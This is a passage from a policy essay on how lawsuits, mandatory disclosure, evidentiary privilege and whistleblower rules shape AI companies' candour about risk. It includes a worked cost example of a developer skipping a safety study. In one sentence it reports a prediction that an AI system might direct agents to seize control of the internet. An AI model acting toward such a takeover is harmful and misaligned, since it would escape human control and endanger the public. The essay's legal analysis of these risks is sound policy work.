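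A dated, specific prediction helps a plaintiff more. In September 2026, Amodei warned that in six months to a year an AI system might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This warning gives a court a time and a mechanism, and other experts can test it against what current agents do. But it still concerns what an AI system could do, and a plaintiff would have to show that one of the defendants' systems would probably do it.

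### Whether liability would silence the companies

If courts punish companies for describing a danger, the companies' lawyers will tell them to stop. According to Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, the wish to avoid regulation is already making AI companies less candid. He writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that their chief executives have often acknowledged the extinction risk but now "prefer to cloud the issue". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

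Losing the private analysis would matter more than losing the public warnings. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a $500 million accident, and a $1 million study would show how to halve that chance. If an accident happens anyway, the study proves that managers knew of the danger, and a jury adds $1 billion in punitive damages.

- Without the study: 2% × $500 million = $10 million.
- With the study: $1 million + 1% × $1.5 billion = $16 million.
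- With the study, if jurors never see it: $1 million + 1% × $500 million = $6 million.

A developer that cared only about money would skip the study, even though it would prevent half the accidents. The example leaves out the drawbacks of skipping it. Jurors may consider it reckless to train a powerful model without studying its dangers, the FTC's rule penalises safety claims made without evidence, and engineers need written analysis to do their jobs. Companies are more likely to keep studying the risk but write vaguer conclusions, or to send everything through their lawyers and claim that it is confidential legal advice, as the tobacco companies did.

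Under mandatory disclosure, every developer has to report its risks, so none gains by keeping quiet. California's SB 53 already requires some of this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everybody else. Current law gives people who buy Anthropic shares a fuller account of the danger than it gives the public, and the second prospectus would correct this. But compulsory warnings tend to become long and indiscriminate. Anthropic's risk factors are more than four times as long as Meta's were when it went public, and a reader has to find the existential risks among warnings about cloud computing contracts. A company that must publish its analysis may also keep anything alarming out of it.

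Congress has protected safety analyses from disclosure in lawsuits in other industries. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send reports about medical errors to a patient safety organisation without giving plaintiffs access to them, although the patient's own records remain available. Courts have mostly refused to create a similar general privilege for companies. In *Dowling v American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court held that routine safety reviews do not need one, because companies have other good reasons to carry them out.

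A privilege for AI developers would encourage honest analysis, but it could also hide the kind of document that exposed the cigarette makers, and companies would be tempted to label ordinary records as safety analysis. A narrower rule would keep the analyses from jurors setting punitive damages, but let regulators read them and judges consider them when deciding whether to grant an injunction. That would remove the $1 billion penalty in the example without hiding the danger from the people who could prevent it. However, some victims would lose their best proof of recklessness, and companies would still have reason to fear that a frank memo might lead to a shutdown. Anthropic already publishes a report of roughly 100 pages on whether its models pose a catastrophic risk, with one appendix redacted, so some disclosure is possible without a privilege.

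*Whistleblower rules* protect employees who report a danger that their company has played down. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. The eight states drew on whistleblowers' accounts to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous. Such rules bring out information that no company would publish voluntarily, and do so before anybody is hurt. But an employee can be sincere and wrong, and a report may reveal security weaknesses that an attacker could use. Managers who fear leaks may also withhold worrying test results from colleagues, including some who would have known how to fix the problem.
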